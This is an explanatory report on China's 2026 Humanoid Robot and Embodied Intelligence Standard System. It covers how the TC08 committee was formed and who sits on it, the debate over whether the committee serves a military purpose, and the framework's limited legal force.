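# China's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI

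## Humanoid robots, embodied AI and how Chinese standards work

On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition), a six-part plan for the standards that makers and users of these robots will need. The state news agency Xinhua, in *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), described the release as a significant step toward regulating the industry. But the plan sets no technical requirements, and most Chinese standards are voluntary, so its practical effect depends on which standards follow and how they become binding.

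### Humanoid robots and embodied AI

A humanoid robot is a robot with a human-like form that uses AI to carry out complex tasks by itself. This is close to the official definition in a draft guideline that MIIT opened for comment in August 2026, as summarised in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A humanoid robot does not need two legs. The planning form for a 2026 deployment programme, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, lists "legged", "wheeled" and "other" as types of humanoid robot. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a paper on humanoid design, includes wheeled bases among common simplifications, along with smaller bodies, fewer sensors and arms without hands.

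Embodied AI is a wider term than "humanoid robot". It means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, and Chinese documents usually call it "embodied intelligence". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, covers humanoids, four-legged robots, driverless vehicles, drones, unmanned boats and robot arms in its yearly survey of the field, *具身智能发展报告* (2026). The February plan puts humanoids and embodied AI into one system. Liang Liang, the secretary-general of the committee behind it, called the humanoid the typical benchmark product of embodied AI in an interview with the Global Times (Chen, 2026, *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*). By contrast, *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines that each do a single job, such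 as sorting or assembly.

### How such a robot fetches a cup of water

*Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for humanoid robots that run errands, such as bringing a cup of water from the kitchen. Its "brain" handles perception and planning, and its "cerebellum" controls the body's movement. Chinese industry documents use the same two terms, which English texts also translate as "large brain" and "small brain".

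The robot first has to find the cup. Cameras and depth sensors capture the room, and sensors in the joints track the robot's posture. If a kettle hides the cup, a vision-language model (AI that handles images and text) picks a better viewpoint, and the robot turns its camera or moves its whole body. The system keeps only the images taken since the body last moved, because images from an earlier position can give the model the wrong locations for objects.

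Next, the model plans the errand by splitting it into subtasks, such as walking to the counter, grasping the cup and carrying it back. At each step it checks a log of earlier commands and their results, and can change the plan.

To plan the walk, the software projects the depth image onto a grid of the floor, marks cells containing anything above a set height as blocked, and computes a path through the free cells. Near the counter, a second routine takes over and looks for the smallest shift of the body that brings the cup within 80% of the arm's length from the shoulder. A separate walking controller, trained by trial and error, converts the resulting commands for speed, turning and body height into movements of the leg joints.

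Liang and colleagues then use an image model to generate a picture of a human hand holding the object, reconstruct the hand and object in three dimensions, and transfer the grip to the robot's fingers. If the grasp fails, the planner detects the failure and starts another attempt.

The motors need instructions much faster than any planner could supply them. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on training humanoids to handle objects, describes a whole-body controller that sets target angles for all joints 50 times a second. A simpler controller below it sets the turning force of each joint 1,000 times a second, applying more force the further the joint is from its target and more damping the faster it moves.

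Makers differ in where they draw the borders between these layers. MERICS describes "vision-language-action" models, which turn camera images and spoken requests into movement in one network, with no separate planner. Some borders are unsettled even in layered designs. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calls the interface between whole-body control and fast finger control "largely unexplored". This makes it harder to standardise the connection between two layers, because most products need to have those layers first.

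### What a technical standard does

A technical standard is a document in which many parties agree on something each would otherwise decide alone. Some standards only define terms. Two companies that both advertise an "autonomous" water-fetching robot may mean different things by the word, and a terminology standard gives them one definition. Others specify interfaces, meaning the plugs, signals and data formats that connect two parts, so that a hospital could fit one company's robot hand to another's robot arm.

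A test method prescribes how to measure something. For a robot that handles cups, it might specify the number and shape of the cups, the lighting and the number of attempts. This makes results comparable but doesn't define what result is good enough. To define that, a standard needs a minimum performance requirement, such as handling 95 out of 100 cups without a spill, or a safety limit, such as a cap on the force with which the robot's arm may hit a person.

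China's first sector standard for embodied AI mostly concerns testing. CAICT and more than 40 other organisations drafted it. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026), it sets out a common framework for benchmark tests and takes effect on 1 June 2026. The deployment programme's planning form gives a better idea of what measurable requirements look like. Its sample entry concerns a robot that plugs test connectors into battery packs. The robot must recognise parts with at least 98% accuracy, place the plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds each time and succeed in at least 99% of attempts. A standard would turn targets like these, set for one workplace, into a common measure for a whole trade.

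Robot makers have their own reasons to want standards. Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the robot company AgiBot and a vice-chair of the MIIT committee, told the Global Times that touch matters in nearly 80% of the factory operations that people do well and conventional automation does badly. Peng sees the lack of a standard technical approach to touch sensors as the bottleneck. According to the survey of robot hands, though, nobody has yet established that every task needs touch. A standard for touch sensors could lower costs, or it could fix a design too early. Companies also find it hard to share training data because neither their software nor their hardware follows common formats, according to MERICS.

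### The Chinese types of standard

The *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017) sets the basic rules. It is cited here in a translation by SESEC, a project that the European Commission and European standards bodies finance to follow standardisation in China. The law took effect on 1 January 2018, and NPC Observer's legislative tracker page, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists that version as current. The central agency is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the market regulator SAMR. Four types of standard matter for robots.

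| Type and code | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The responsible ministry organises the drafting, SAC approves the project and numbers the standard, and the State Council or a body it authorises approves the text | Products must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary |
| Sector standard (for example JB/T for machinery) | A ministry, for its own industry | Voluntary |
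| Group standard (T/ and the association's letters) | Associations, federations and industry alliances | Voluntary; members can agree to apply it |

The law also provides for local standards and for standards that companies write for themselves. No voluntary standard may set lower requirements than a mandatory national standard.

Article 10 reserves mandatory standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product that doesn't meet a mandatory standard. A company that does so faces civil liability and penalties under the product quality, import inspection and consumer protection laws, and in serious cases criminal charges. For example, a mandatory (GB) standard on grip force would keep a non-compliant water-fetching robot off the market, while a recommended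 (GB/T) standard that set the same value would not.

MIIT's own technical committees write sector standards, as SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Sector TC on Intelligent Manufacturing* notes about the intelligent manufacturing committee. The humanoid robot committee can therefore produce only voluntary standards on its own authority. The ministry has to go through SAC and the State Council to get a mandatory standard.

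Group standards are the quickest to appear. One early example for embodied AI is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *具身智能语料库建设导则* (2025), numbered T/SAIAS 018-2024, a guide to building collections of training data. In August 2023 SAMR issued provisions, which SESEC translated, for converting good group standards into recommended national ones.

SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026), a presentation from April, counts more than 50,000 national standards (just over 2,500 of them mandatory), more than 150,000 sector and local standards, and more than 122,000 group standards. These standards overlap and sometimes contradict each other. Drones alone have over 400 group standards. This is one reason a ministry would want a plan before companies and associations start writing standards for a new product.

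### From proposal to entry into force

The *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022, SESEC translation), which took effect in March 2023, set out the procedure for national standards. Anyone, including a private citizen, may propose a standard. For a recommended standard, a technical committee assesses the proposal, and a ministry or industry association reviews it. The committee then applies to SAC with a first draft and an explanation of why the standard is necessary and feasible. SAC has specialists assess the application and seeks public comment on the project, normally for at least 30 days. If SAC approves the project, it issues a project plan, and the time limit for developing the standard begins.

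A working group writes the draft and publishes it for comment, normally for at least 60 days. China also notifies the World Trade Organization of mandatory drafts. The technical committee then reviews the text at a meeting. If no committee exists, a panel of at least 15 experts reviews it, and if the panel has to vote, three quarters must be in favour. The people who drafted the standard may not review it. The process should normally take no more than 18 months for a recommended standard, with a possible 6-month extension, and 24 months for a mandatory one, with a possible 12-month extension.

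After a last check of the documents, the standard is approved, numbered and published. It takes effect after a transition period, during which companies may still follow the older standard if there is one. The standard is later reviewed, usually within five years.

For technology that is still developing, the Measures provide a softer option called a guidance document, coded GB/Z. Much of the early national work on embodied AI takes this form. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists nine projects of SAC's AI subcommittee, SC42, on subjects such as data quality and trustworthiness, and all nine have the letter Z in their project numbers.

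### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A voluntary standard becomes mandatory most clearly when a binding rule refers to it. Several sector standards for forklift trucks are officially voluntary, but manufacturers have to comply with them because a safety regulation for special vehicles refers to them. SESEC's *China Revises Rules on Sector Standards Management* gives this example as a warning to foreign companies.

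A regulator can achieve much the same result without formally referring to a standard. The recommended standard on personal information, GB/T 35273, is not binding. Li and Zhou point out in *China proposes significant amendments to the national standard on personal information protection* that regulators and businesses still widely use it as the benchmark for compliance with the privacy law. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the law.

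Purchase contracts can make a recommended standard binding, and the Measures encourage the use of such standards in government procurement. If a public hospital writes a GB/T standard for service robots into its tender, every bidder has to meet it, but a maker that sells only to hotels does not. A company can also bind itself by declaring that it follows a standard. Articles 27 and 36 of the law require companies to disclose which standards they follow and make them liable if their products fall short.

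The use of standards in certification and subsidy is more contested. Certifiers need a standard to test against, and a city that subsidises robots can require them to comply with one. SESEC's April presentation lists subsidy and credit incentives among the areas where China's standards strategy has advanced. But the rules for sector standards changed in June 2024, and Xinhua's *China revises industrial standards regulation* (2023) reported that the new rules forbid using these standards to issue licences and certifications, set qualifications for incentives or restrict competition. It is hard to tell how well the ban works. The SESEC presentation, drawing on a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, describes as overreach local standards for connected vehicles that set conditions for entering the local market.

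Making a standard mandatory does not guarantee compliance either. According to that official, only 55.5% of the relevant businesses knew of a key mandatory food safety standard more than five years after its adoption. A voluntary standard that a large customer requires may well change more products than a mandatory one that inspectors lack the equipment to check.

### A standard system is a plan

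A standard system sorts a field's standards into categories. It covers standards that exist, those in progress and those that still need to be written, but sets no requirements of its own.

MIIT had already issued a similar guideline for AI standards in June 2024, together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), a translation of that document by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI standards into seven parts, from basic terms to safety and governance, and gives each category a letter code and a short description. Its targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and sector standards, over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards.

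The 2024 guideline already included embodied AI, as the last named category under "key technologies". Its one-sentence entry lists topics such as simulation, navigation and learning of behaviour, but sets no requirements that an engineer could test a robot against. Intelligent robots had a separate entry under products, and the February plan later joined the two subjects.

The categories can also change before such a plan is final. The January 2024 draft translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) had six parts. After a two-week comment period, the final version had a seventh, on the use of AI in manufacturing.

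The February 2026 plan is the same kind of document, although it came from a committee of one ministry rather than from four state bodies. In an interview in Yang (2026), *需求牵引，稳步推进人形机器人与具身智能标准化*, Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat described it as a top-level framework for the standards that would follow. The plan can therefore include categories that have no standard yet. SESEC's article on the release lists 14 selected projects on embodied AI and humanoids, most of them out for comment, in drafting or at an earlier stage. Two were awaiting approval, and SAC's subcommittee had cancelled one on how to grade the intelligence of such systems.

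## 2023 to 2025: from industrial policy to a standards committee

On 22 August 2023, four Chinese state bodies (MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Energy Administration and SAC, according to SESEC) put humanoid robots on the agenda for new standards. Their plan, *新产业标准化领航工程实施方案（2023－2035年）* (2023), covers eight emerging industries, such as electric cars and civil aviation, and nine "future industries" at an earlier stage. Humanoid robots are fourth among the nine, after quantum information and before generative AI. The plan lists industrial robots separately, under high-end equipment.

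In 2023, the four bodies wanted standards for humanoids on terminology, body structure, ethics, perception, navigation and autonomous decision-making. They asked only for preliminary research, the study that comes before a formal project, on components, performance tests, uses and safety. The MIIT committee now treats safety standards as urgent.

The targets cover all new industries together. For example, the four bodies wanted more than 2,000 new national and sector standards by 2025, with no separate figure for humanoids. Two general instructions mattered more for robots. Officials were to form technical committees for emerging fields when needed, and to cite suitable standards in industrial policies. Such citations can give a voluntary standard some of the force it lacks by itself.

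### The ministry's plans for humanoid robots

Later in 2023 MIIT issued guiding opinions on humanoid robots alone, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023). The ministry expected humanoids to become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles, and called them a new high ground in technological competition. By 2025 it wanted Chinese humanoids to reach an internationally advanced level and enter batch production, and two or three Chinese companies to have global influence. By 2027 it wanted the industry to have a secure supply chain and be an important source of growth.

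Standards were one way to pursue these goals, alongside investment funds, training and pilot projects. MIIT called for a standards roadmap and for work in four areas: common foundations, system evaluation, safety and trustworthiness, and applications. It wanted test methods with measurable indicators for intelligence, reliability and safety, and Chinese standards that would "go out" into the world. The opinions set goals for officials but gave robot makers no new legal duties.

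In 2024 MIIT and six other departments made humanoids a priority in a joint statement on future industries, and several provinces and cities followed with their own support, as Chinascope's *China Accelerates Development of Humanoid Robot Industry* describes. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* links the policy support to large innovation centres in coastal cities and provinces, which work with top universities and technology firms. Two of these centres later supplied vice-chairs for the standards committee.

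MIIT proposed that committee in *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案* and took comments on the plan from 30 September to 6 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the Plan for the Establishment…*. The ministry already planned a standard system with five parts: common foundations, safety, complete robots and key technologies, components, and applications. The committee was to begin with the standards that industry needed soonest, on perception and decision-making, object handling, core component interfaces, and simulation and testing. Standards for safety and ethics were again left for preliminary research, as were those for particular industries.

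The document also lists the uses for which the committee would write standards: factory work, logistics, entertainment, home care, security patrols, disaster rescue and dangerous work. The last three are relevant to the argument about the committee's military purpose.

More than a year passed before MIIT named any members. Meanwhile, the first national standards projects for humanoids won approval in April 2025, according to the Beijing municipal government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee made the technology a focus of its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The plan itself lists embodied AI as one of six future industries and mentions standardisation 15 times, Yin Chengxin of the standards committee's secretariat told Yang (2026).

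### The founding of TC08

On 24 November 2025 MIIT published a list of 65 proposed committee members for public comment. It gave "industrial development and the needs of industry management" as its reason, as quoted in the Xinhua Daily's *王兴兴、彭志辉,有新身份* (2025). TechNode reported that the list included senior executives from Huawei, ZTE and the car maker XPeng, and scholars from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities.

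The ministry founded the committee, known as TC08, in Beijing on 26 December. By then it had 76 members, and its name and scope had expanded to include embodied intelligence, the term that the Five-Year Plan uses. The 2024 proposal and the November list were for a committee on humanoid robots. A vice-minister, Ke Jixin, spoke at the founding meeting, and the members approved a charter, working rules for the secretariat and a procedure for writing and revising standards, according to Zhitongcaijing (2025).

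MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee, which has five vice-chairs. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree and Peng Zhihui co-founded AgiBot, two of China's best-known makers of humanoids. Jiang Lei comes from Humanoid Robots (Shanghai) and Xiong Youjun from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, both state-backed centres that develop shared technology. The fifth vice-chair is also secretary-general and runs the daily work from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a society under MIIT that hosts the secretariat. This person's given name is a character with two readings (靓), so China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) has Liang Liang, while SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* has Liang Jing.

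Three deputy secretaries-general come from institutes under the ministry: Sun Chuanxing from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), Gong Huiqi from CAICT and Wang Min from MIIT's Fifth Institute.

According to SESEC, more than half of the members come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* confirms the total of 76 members, but whether most come from companies depends on how one classifies the innovation centres.

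| Where the members come from | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies | 35 |
| State-backed humanoid robot innovation centres in company form | 5 |
| Universities | 14 |
| MIIT, its institutes and the Chinese Institute of Electronics | 12 |
| Other research institutes and centres | 10 |

Companies hold 40 seats (53%) if the five centres are counted as companies, and 35 (46%) if they are not. The company seats go well beyond robot makers. The appliance makers Haier and Hisense have one each, as do the car maker Chery, the online retailer JD.com and China Southern Power Grid, a state utility that could use robots on its network.

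No foreign company has a seat on the committee, although the four state bodies had promised foreign-invested firms an open and fair chance to take part in standards work in their August 2023 plan. Foreign firms might still comment on drafts, but they have no vote when Unitree, AgiBot and their Chinese competitors settle the text.

TC08 has six working groups: general matters, limbs and components, "brain-inspired" and intelligent computing, complete robots and systems, applications, and safety. Safety had a working group from the start, whereas in the 2024 proposal it was one of the later topics. The committee planned another group, on data, in July 2026.

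### The official reasons

The official reasons for creating the committee were mostly economic. Standards were not keeping up with the industry's rapid growth, according to the Securities Times' *人形机器人产业迎利好* (2025). Makers used different basic interfaces, which raised the cost of working together, and the lack of rules for using robots hurt the market's trust. The committee would therefore start with standards on multimodal perception, data collection, general requirements for complete robots and general safety principles.

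Yin gave a similar explanation in August 2026, saying that companies had been working on their own and that common interfaces, data formats and safety requirements would let them divide the work. A maker of robot joints, for instance, could produce one model in large numbers instead of a different one for each customer.

This account is plausible and matches the order of work that MIIT proposed in 2024. But it leaves out part of the ministry's guiding opinions, which describe humanoids as a field of international competition and Chinese standards as something to export. Cheaper cooperation between Chinese firms would also serve that aim.

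### The overlap with SC42

When MIIT founded TC08, other committees were already writing standards for embodied AI. The most important was SC42, SAC's subcommittee for AI, whose secretariat is at CESI. In principle, SC42 prepares national standards and guidance documents, while TC08 prepares sector standards for MIIT. But their subjects overlap, and a robot maker may care little which committee prepared a standard.

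By July 2025 embodied AI was one of five priorities for the national group that coordinates AI standards, according to SESEC. In December SC42 held a three-day meeting that ended on the day TC08 was founded. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes an evaluation system that SC42's working group on embodied intelligence was building from five standards. These covered trustworthiness, a six-level scale of intelligence (L0 to L5), large models, data quality and data collection. The data collection standard was a sector standard, so even the formal division was not strict.

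The same working group reviewed a draft on unique identification codes for humanoid robots. The experts thought the codes were necessary for tracing products, and discussed whether the scheme could work in practice and how to promote it in the market. Two months later, TC08 launched its own initiative on robot identity.

SESEC speculates that TC08 will complicate an existing competition. MIIT had set up its own AI committee, TC01, in 2024, which SESEC saw as a rival to SC42. TC08 was the ministry's second committee in SC42's area. SESEC itself calls this speculation, and its article gives no example of the two committees blocking each other's projects or publishing conflicting requirements.

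There are also strong ties between them. Sun Chuanxing, one of TC08's deputy secretaries-general, is the main liaison for SC42's working group on embodied intelligence. CESI's experts co-chair TC08's group on brain-inspired and intelligent computing, SESEC reports, and the institute has promised to coordinate the two programmes. At a meeting five days after TC08's founding, its chair, Xie Shaofeng, also told TC01 to clarify its tasks, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. MIIT administers SC42's parent committee, TC28, under joint guidance with SAC, so any competition between the committees is largely under one ministry.

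Other committees are still doing parallel work. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* describes a new embodied intelligence group, WG 41, which brought together more than 90 representatives of robot makers, research institutes and users around the start of June 2026. The group was working on simulation platforms, operating systems, the path from data collection to a trained model, and general performance requirements with test methods. Much of this also falls within TC08's remit. The national committee for robots, TC591, has also had a working group on intelligent robots and information safety since August 2023.

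Companies will probably have to duplicate work. A humanoid maker may have to send engineers to several committees and watch for two definitions of the same quantity. The coordinating group for AI standards should be able to limit this by assigning each subject to one committee, but the projects of June 2026 suggest that it has not clearly done so for embodied AI. Foreign firms may find SC42 easier to join. Siemens helped develop two SC42 standards for large AI models and was the only foreign company to do so.

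### The case for a military purpose

On 18 December 2025, a week before the committee was founded, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a very different reading of it. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) argues that the committee is a strategic coordination mechanism, not a neutral technical forum. Military–civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military industry so that each can use the other's technology. Cheung worked from the proposed list of 65, and most of the evidence is who was on it.

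The most direct link to the armed forces is Fan Chang, from the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CETC supplies electronic warfare and command systems to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the 43rd Institute has supported major military aerospace programmes. Cheung also points to three members from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep ties to military research: Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. A fourth university, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, is outside that group but has helped design military drones. Cheung infers from their presence that military needs will probably influence the standards, for example by requiring secure communications or resistance to electromagnetic interference, and that the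 process will make humanoids "dual-use by design".

Two members have backgrounds in cryptography and industrial security. Zhu Hao heads a standards department at the China Academy of Industrial Internet. The academy is also MIIT's centre for applied cryptography and promotes Chinese encryption under the 2019 Cryptography Law. Li Wei works at a centre that supports the protection of critical information systems. Cheung concludes that Chinese humanoids will have to use domestic encryption, which would make them harder to connect with foreign systems and could give the state a way to supervise the robots.

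Cheung's last group consists of companies under American restrictions. The United States has put SenseTime on two sanctions lists for its part in mass surveillance, and the Department of Defense classifies China Mobile as a Chinese military company. Huawei and ZTE, which Cheung also counts as restricted, work mainly on the networks that connect fleets of robots.

### What a list of members can show

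The final list of 76 supports Cheung's account of the membership. It includes all twelve of the people and companies in these groups, among them a member from a disaster research institute. It also includes a member from Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, which strengthens the case although Cheung does not mention it.

The membership list is much weaker evidence of what the standards will require. Twelve seats are less than a sixth of the total. A small group can still shape a standard if its members write the draft, but the list doesn't show who writes what. It is also unclear whether MIIT chose the universities for their military work. The ministry runs the Seven Sons, so it would have had reason to invite them onto a committee for almost any kind of advanced machine. Haier and Hisense also have seats, and by the same reasoning these would be equally good evidence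 that the standards will suit household appliances.

Cheung mistakenly presents the disaster researcher, Han Zhenfeng, as an example of a member from an organisation under the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Han's institute belongs to the civilian Ministry of Emergency Management. Cheung points out that a robot that can clear rubble could also help soldiers in a ruined city, but this would be true whoever wrote the standard.

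The problem with the encryption argument is that TC08's standards are voluntary, so they can't impose an encryption rule by themselves. Chinese law may well require domestic encryption in some robots, and a standard could then explain how to comply. But the obligation would come from the law, and Zhu Hao's seat would add little to what the law already implied. The American lists record judgements about surveillance and military business. They may give foreign buyers a reason for caution, but they contain no information about what a standard for robot joints will require.

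MIIT's documents are better evidence for part of Cheung's thesis. In its 2023 guiding opinions, the ministry called for humanoids that could guard important sites, move fast over difficult terrain and assess situations for themselves. The 2024 proposal included security patrols in the committee's work. The two documents show that the state wanted security uses from the beginning, although neither mentions the armed forces and both give more space to factories and services.

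Standards that make robot parts cheaper and easier to replace will almost certainly help any buyer, including the PLA. The stronger claim, that military needs will determine the requirements, needs evidence from the standards, such as a resistance to jamming that no factory or hospital would pay for, or a compulsory link to a state system. In December 2025 TC08 had not yet published any standards. It chose to start with subjects that a purely civilian committee would also have needed, such as data collection and general safety.

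## February 2026: the Beijing meeting and what it released

TC08 held its first annual meeting on 28 February 2026, two months after its founding. It met in Beijing's E-Town, a development zone for high-tech industry, under the name Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence Standardization (HEIS). CCTV reported that officials, companies, researchers and investors attended. Public interest was high because humanoids had just performed in the televised Spring Festival Gala. The online retailer JD.com saw a surge in robot-related sales after the gala, according to *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (Guo, 2026).

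The meeting almost certainly took place on Saturday, 28 February. CCTV's report from that day describes it as taking place "today", and Xinhua also gives Saturday. The photo captions in China Daily's *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) give 27 February, but a later article by Guo, who took the photographs, gives Saturday.

More than 120 research institutions, companies and users developed the framework under the committee's direction, according to Xinhua. Robotics and Automation News gives the same figure but also reports that more than 120 people attended the meeting, which looks like a misreading. TC08 has 76 members, so more than 40 of the contributing institutions had no seat on it. Their names do not appear to be public, so it is unclear who wrote which part or whether any foreign company contributed.

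### The priority list and the two initiatives

The committee released four documents: the framework, a list of priority standards and two initiatives, which are public appeals to the industry.

SESEC describes the list as an initial one containing 52 standards. CCTV calls it a list of key standards projects, which is more exact because these were mostly standards the committee still wanted written. The full list does not appear to be public. SESEC's article includes a table of 14 projects, but presents it as a selection by SC42 rather than an extract from the list. Only one of the 14 is TC08's own, a sector standard on managing a humanoid robot over its whole life, which was still in preliminary research. That standard is probably among the 52, but this is a guess.

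Statements from committee members give a rough idea of the rest. In a television interview excerpted by China Daily, Liang Liang, the secretary-general, and Jiang Lei, a vice-chair, said that TC08 would take the lead on core standards for key components, data and models, but that safety standards were the most pressing. These would cover batteries, hardware reliability, and when a robot may decide for itself and when a person must step in. The immediate priorities for Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, were common definitions of tasks, ways of evaluating robots, and safety.

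Jiang wanted the committee to finish each standard within six months, according to Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics poised to spur industry* (2026). A recommended national standard may normally take up to 18 months. Jiang also insisted on "usable standards" with strong mechanisms for putting them into practice, but Xinhua does not describe the mechanisms.

The full texts of the two initiatives do not seem to be public either. CCTV gives their titles, which translate as the Cooperation Initiative on Building an Identity Management Mechanism for Humanoid Robots and the Initiative on the Safe Development of the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Industry. The most detailed account of their content is one sentence in GMT8 Press' *The annual conference on the standardization of humanoid robots and embodied intelligence* (2026), a translated summary of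 a Chinese newspaper report. According to that sentence, the committee called on all parties to work together on a "scientific" system for managing robots' identities, strengthen the industry's defences against safety risks, and develop safety standards alongside new technology.

It is unclear whether any company signed the initiatives, what an identity record would contain, or who could read it. A maker could use the record to trace a faulty joint, but an authority could also use it to trace the robot's owner. TC08 acted on the idea quickly. In June it led the launch of a platform that can give every humanoid a unique identity, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

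### Why officials and companies wanted a framework

Chen reported four reasons that Liang gave the Global Times. Common specifications for the interfaces, performance and testing of core parts would make different companies' parts compatible and cheaper to mass-produce. Standards for particular settings would specify for makers what a robot must be able to do there. Safety standards would reassure buyers who worry about accidents and compliance. A fast track for urgent standards and regular updates to the framework would help the committee keep pace with the technology.

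Wang Xingxing showed the meeting a video of robots assembling parts in a factory. He said Unitree wanted humanoids to carry out long chains of tasks, and that real work of this kind required industry-wide standards. Long chains are difficult because small failure rates compound. A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete a 20-step job about two times in three. Common task definitions and scoring would let a factory compare two makers' robots on the same job, though they would not improve the robots themselves.

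Other founders talked about consistency, meaning whether every robot in a batch behaves the same. Chen Jianyu of Robotera described a batch in which several robots walked badly. After a long search, the company found that a worker had applied glue poorly while assembling the motors. Gao Jiyang of Galaxea said that even slight mechanical differences between robots can grow once a large AI model controls them, so each robot needs careful calibration. A standard motor test might have caught the bad glue, but some faults appear only after long use. Chen's own remedies were to improve products quickly and to keep a "notebook of mistakes", neither of which requires a standard.

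The case for standards is stronger for data, because no company can fix the current inconsistency alone. Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Guo that companies record and label their robots' movements in different ways, so developers repeat work that others have already done.

UBTECH, another large Chinese maker of humanoids, saw the release as a sign of systematic state guidance that would help the industry mature faster, according to Humanoid Guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System*, which summarises a Global Times report. Xu Jincheng, the head of the touch-sensor company PaXini, thought continued progress might give China a significant role in shaping international standards.

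Almost all of these people had an interest in the framework. Xinhua attributes the prediction that it will speed up development and cut costs to "industry experts", but most of those it quotes are officers of the committee that produced it. Unitree and AgiBot, whose founders are vice-chairs, would also benefit if the common interfaces resembled the ones they already use. Their account of the industry's problems is still credible, because it is specific and not always flattering to their own products. In February there was much less evidence that the framework would solve them.

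### The bottlenecks that remain

Jiang Lei was more cautious than most. Jiang said the industry had gone "from zero to one" and now had to get "from one to 10". Jiang listed four obstacles: uses scattered across many settings, high costs, AI models that cope poorly with new situations, and some dependence on imported core components. Jiang also saw the shortage of data as a critical problem, wanted more large models designed for humanoids, and thought the key was to connect the industry's separate efforts.

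The television interview with Liang and Jiang adds computing power, dexterous hands and electronic skin to the list. Unless these improve, it will be hard to use humanoids in ordinary households. The two advised the public not to expect too much in the short term.

Standards can help with some of this. A common format would let companies pool their data, although collecting robot data would still be slow and expensive. Common interfaces would make it easier to replace an imported part with a Chinese one, if a good enough Chinese part exists. But standardizing how models are tested would not make them better at tasks such as grasping an unfamiliar cup.

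Another difficulty is that a humanoid model may stay competitive for only one or two years, so neither the maker nor its suppliers can easily reach large volumes, according to Zhao Tongyang, the founder of EngineAI. Zhao compared humanoids with cars, where each part may have dozens or even hundreds of mature suppliers after nearly a century of development. Standard parts could help because a supplier could sell the same joint for several generations of robots, but such rapid change is also a reason not to fix the design of those parts too early. Ruan similarly argues in *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* that standards should give the industry a framework without making it rigid. Standards for interfaces and test methods can probably do this more easily than standards for designs.

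The speakers disagreed about how far the industry had come. Xinhua describes 2025 as China's first year of mass production, citing ministry figures of more than 140 makers and 330 models. Xiong Youjun, another vice-chair, thought 2026 might be the first such year, and said many humanoids were still samples that had just left the laboratory. Zhao considered the industry far from mass production by the standards of car making. The ministry's figures can't resolve the disagreement because they count makers and models, not robots built.

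### The framework's legal status

The framework is not binding, because it is only a plan and the committee that wrote it can issue only voluntary standards. CCTV reported that the committee would next develop sector standards within the framework. In August, Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that work on several mandatory national standards was still at the research stage.

It also lacked the formal backing that similar plans have had. For example, MIIT and SAC issued their guide to smart manufacturing standards, *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), with a joint notice that has an official document number and in which they tell provincial authorities to carry out the guide. The February framework came out at a committee's annual meeting, and none of the main news reports mentions such a notice. Xinhua reported that in August the ministry opened its own draft guideline, with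 the same six areas, for public comment, which suggests that it had not yet adopted the committee's plan as its own policy. Even an adopted guideline would only direct the work of officials and standards committees.

Many news reports made the framework sound stronger than this:

- Xinhua wrote of "clear regulatory lane markings now in place".
- CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) has "national standards" in the headline but "national standard system" in the text.
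- Humanoid Guide's *China Sets National Standards for Humanoid Robotics* calls the release "a formal regulatory framework".
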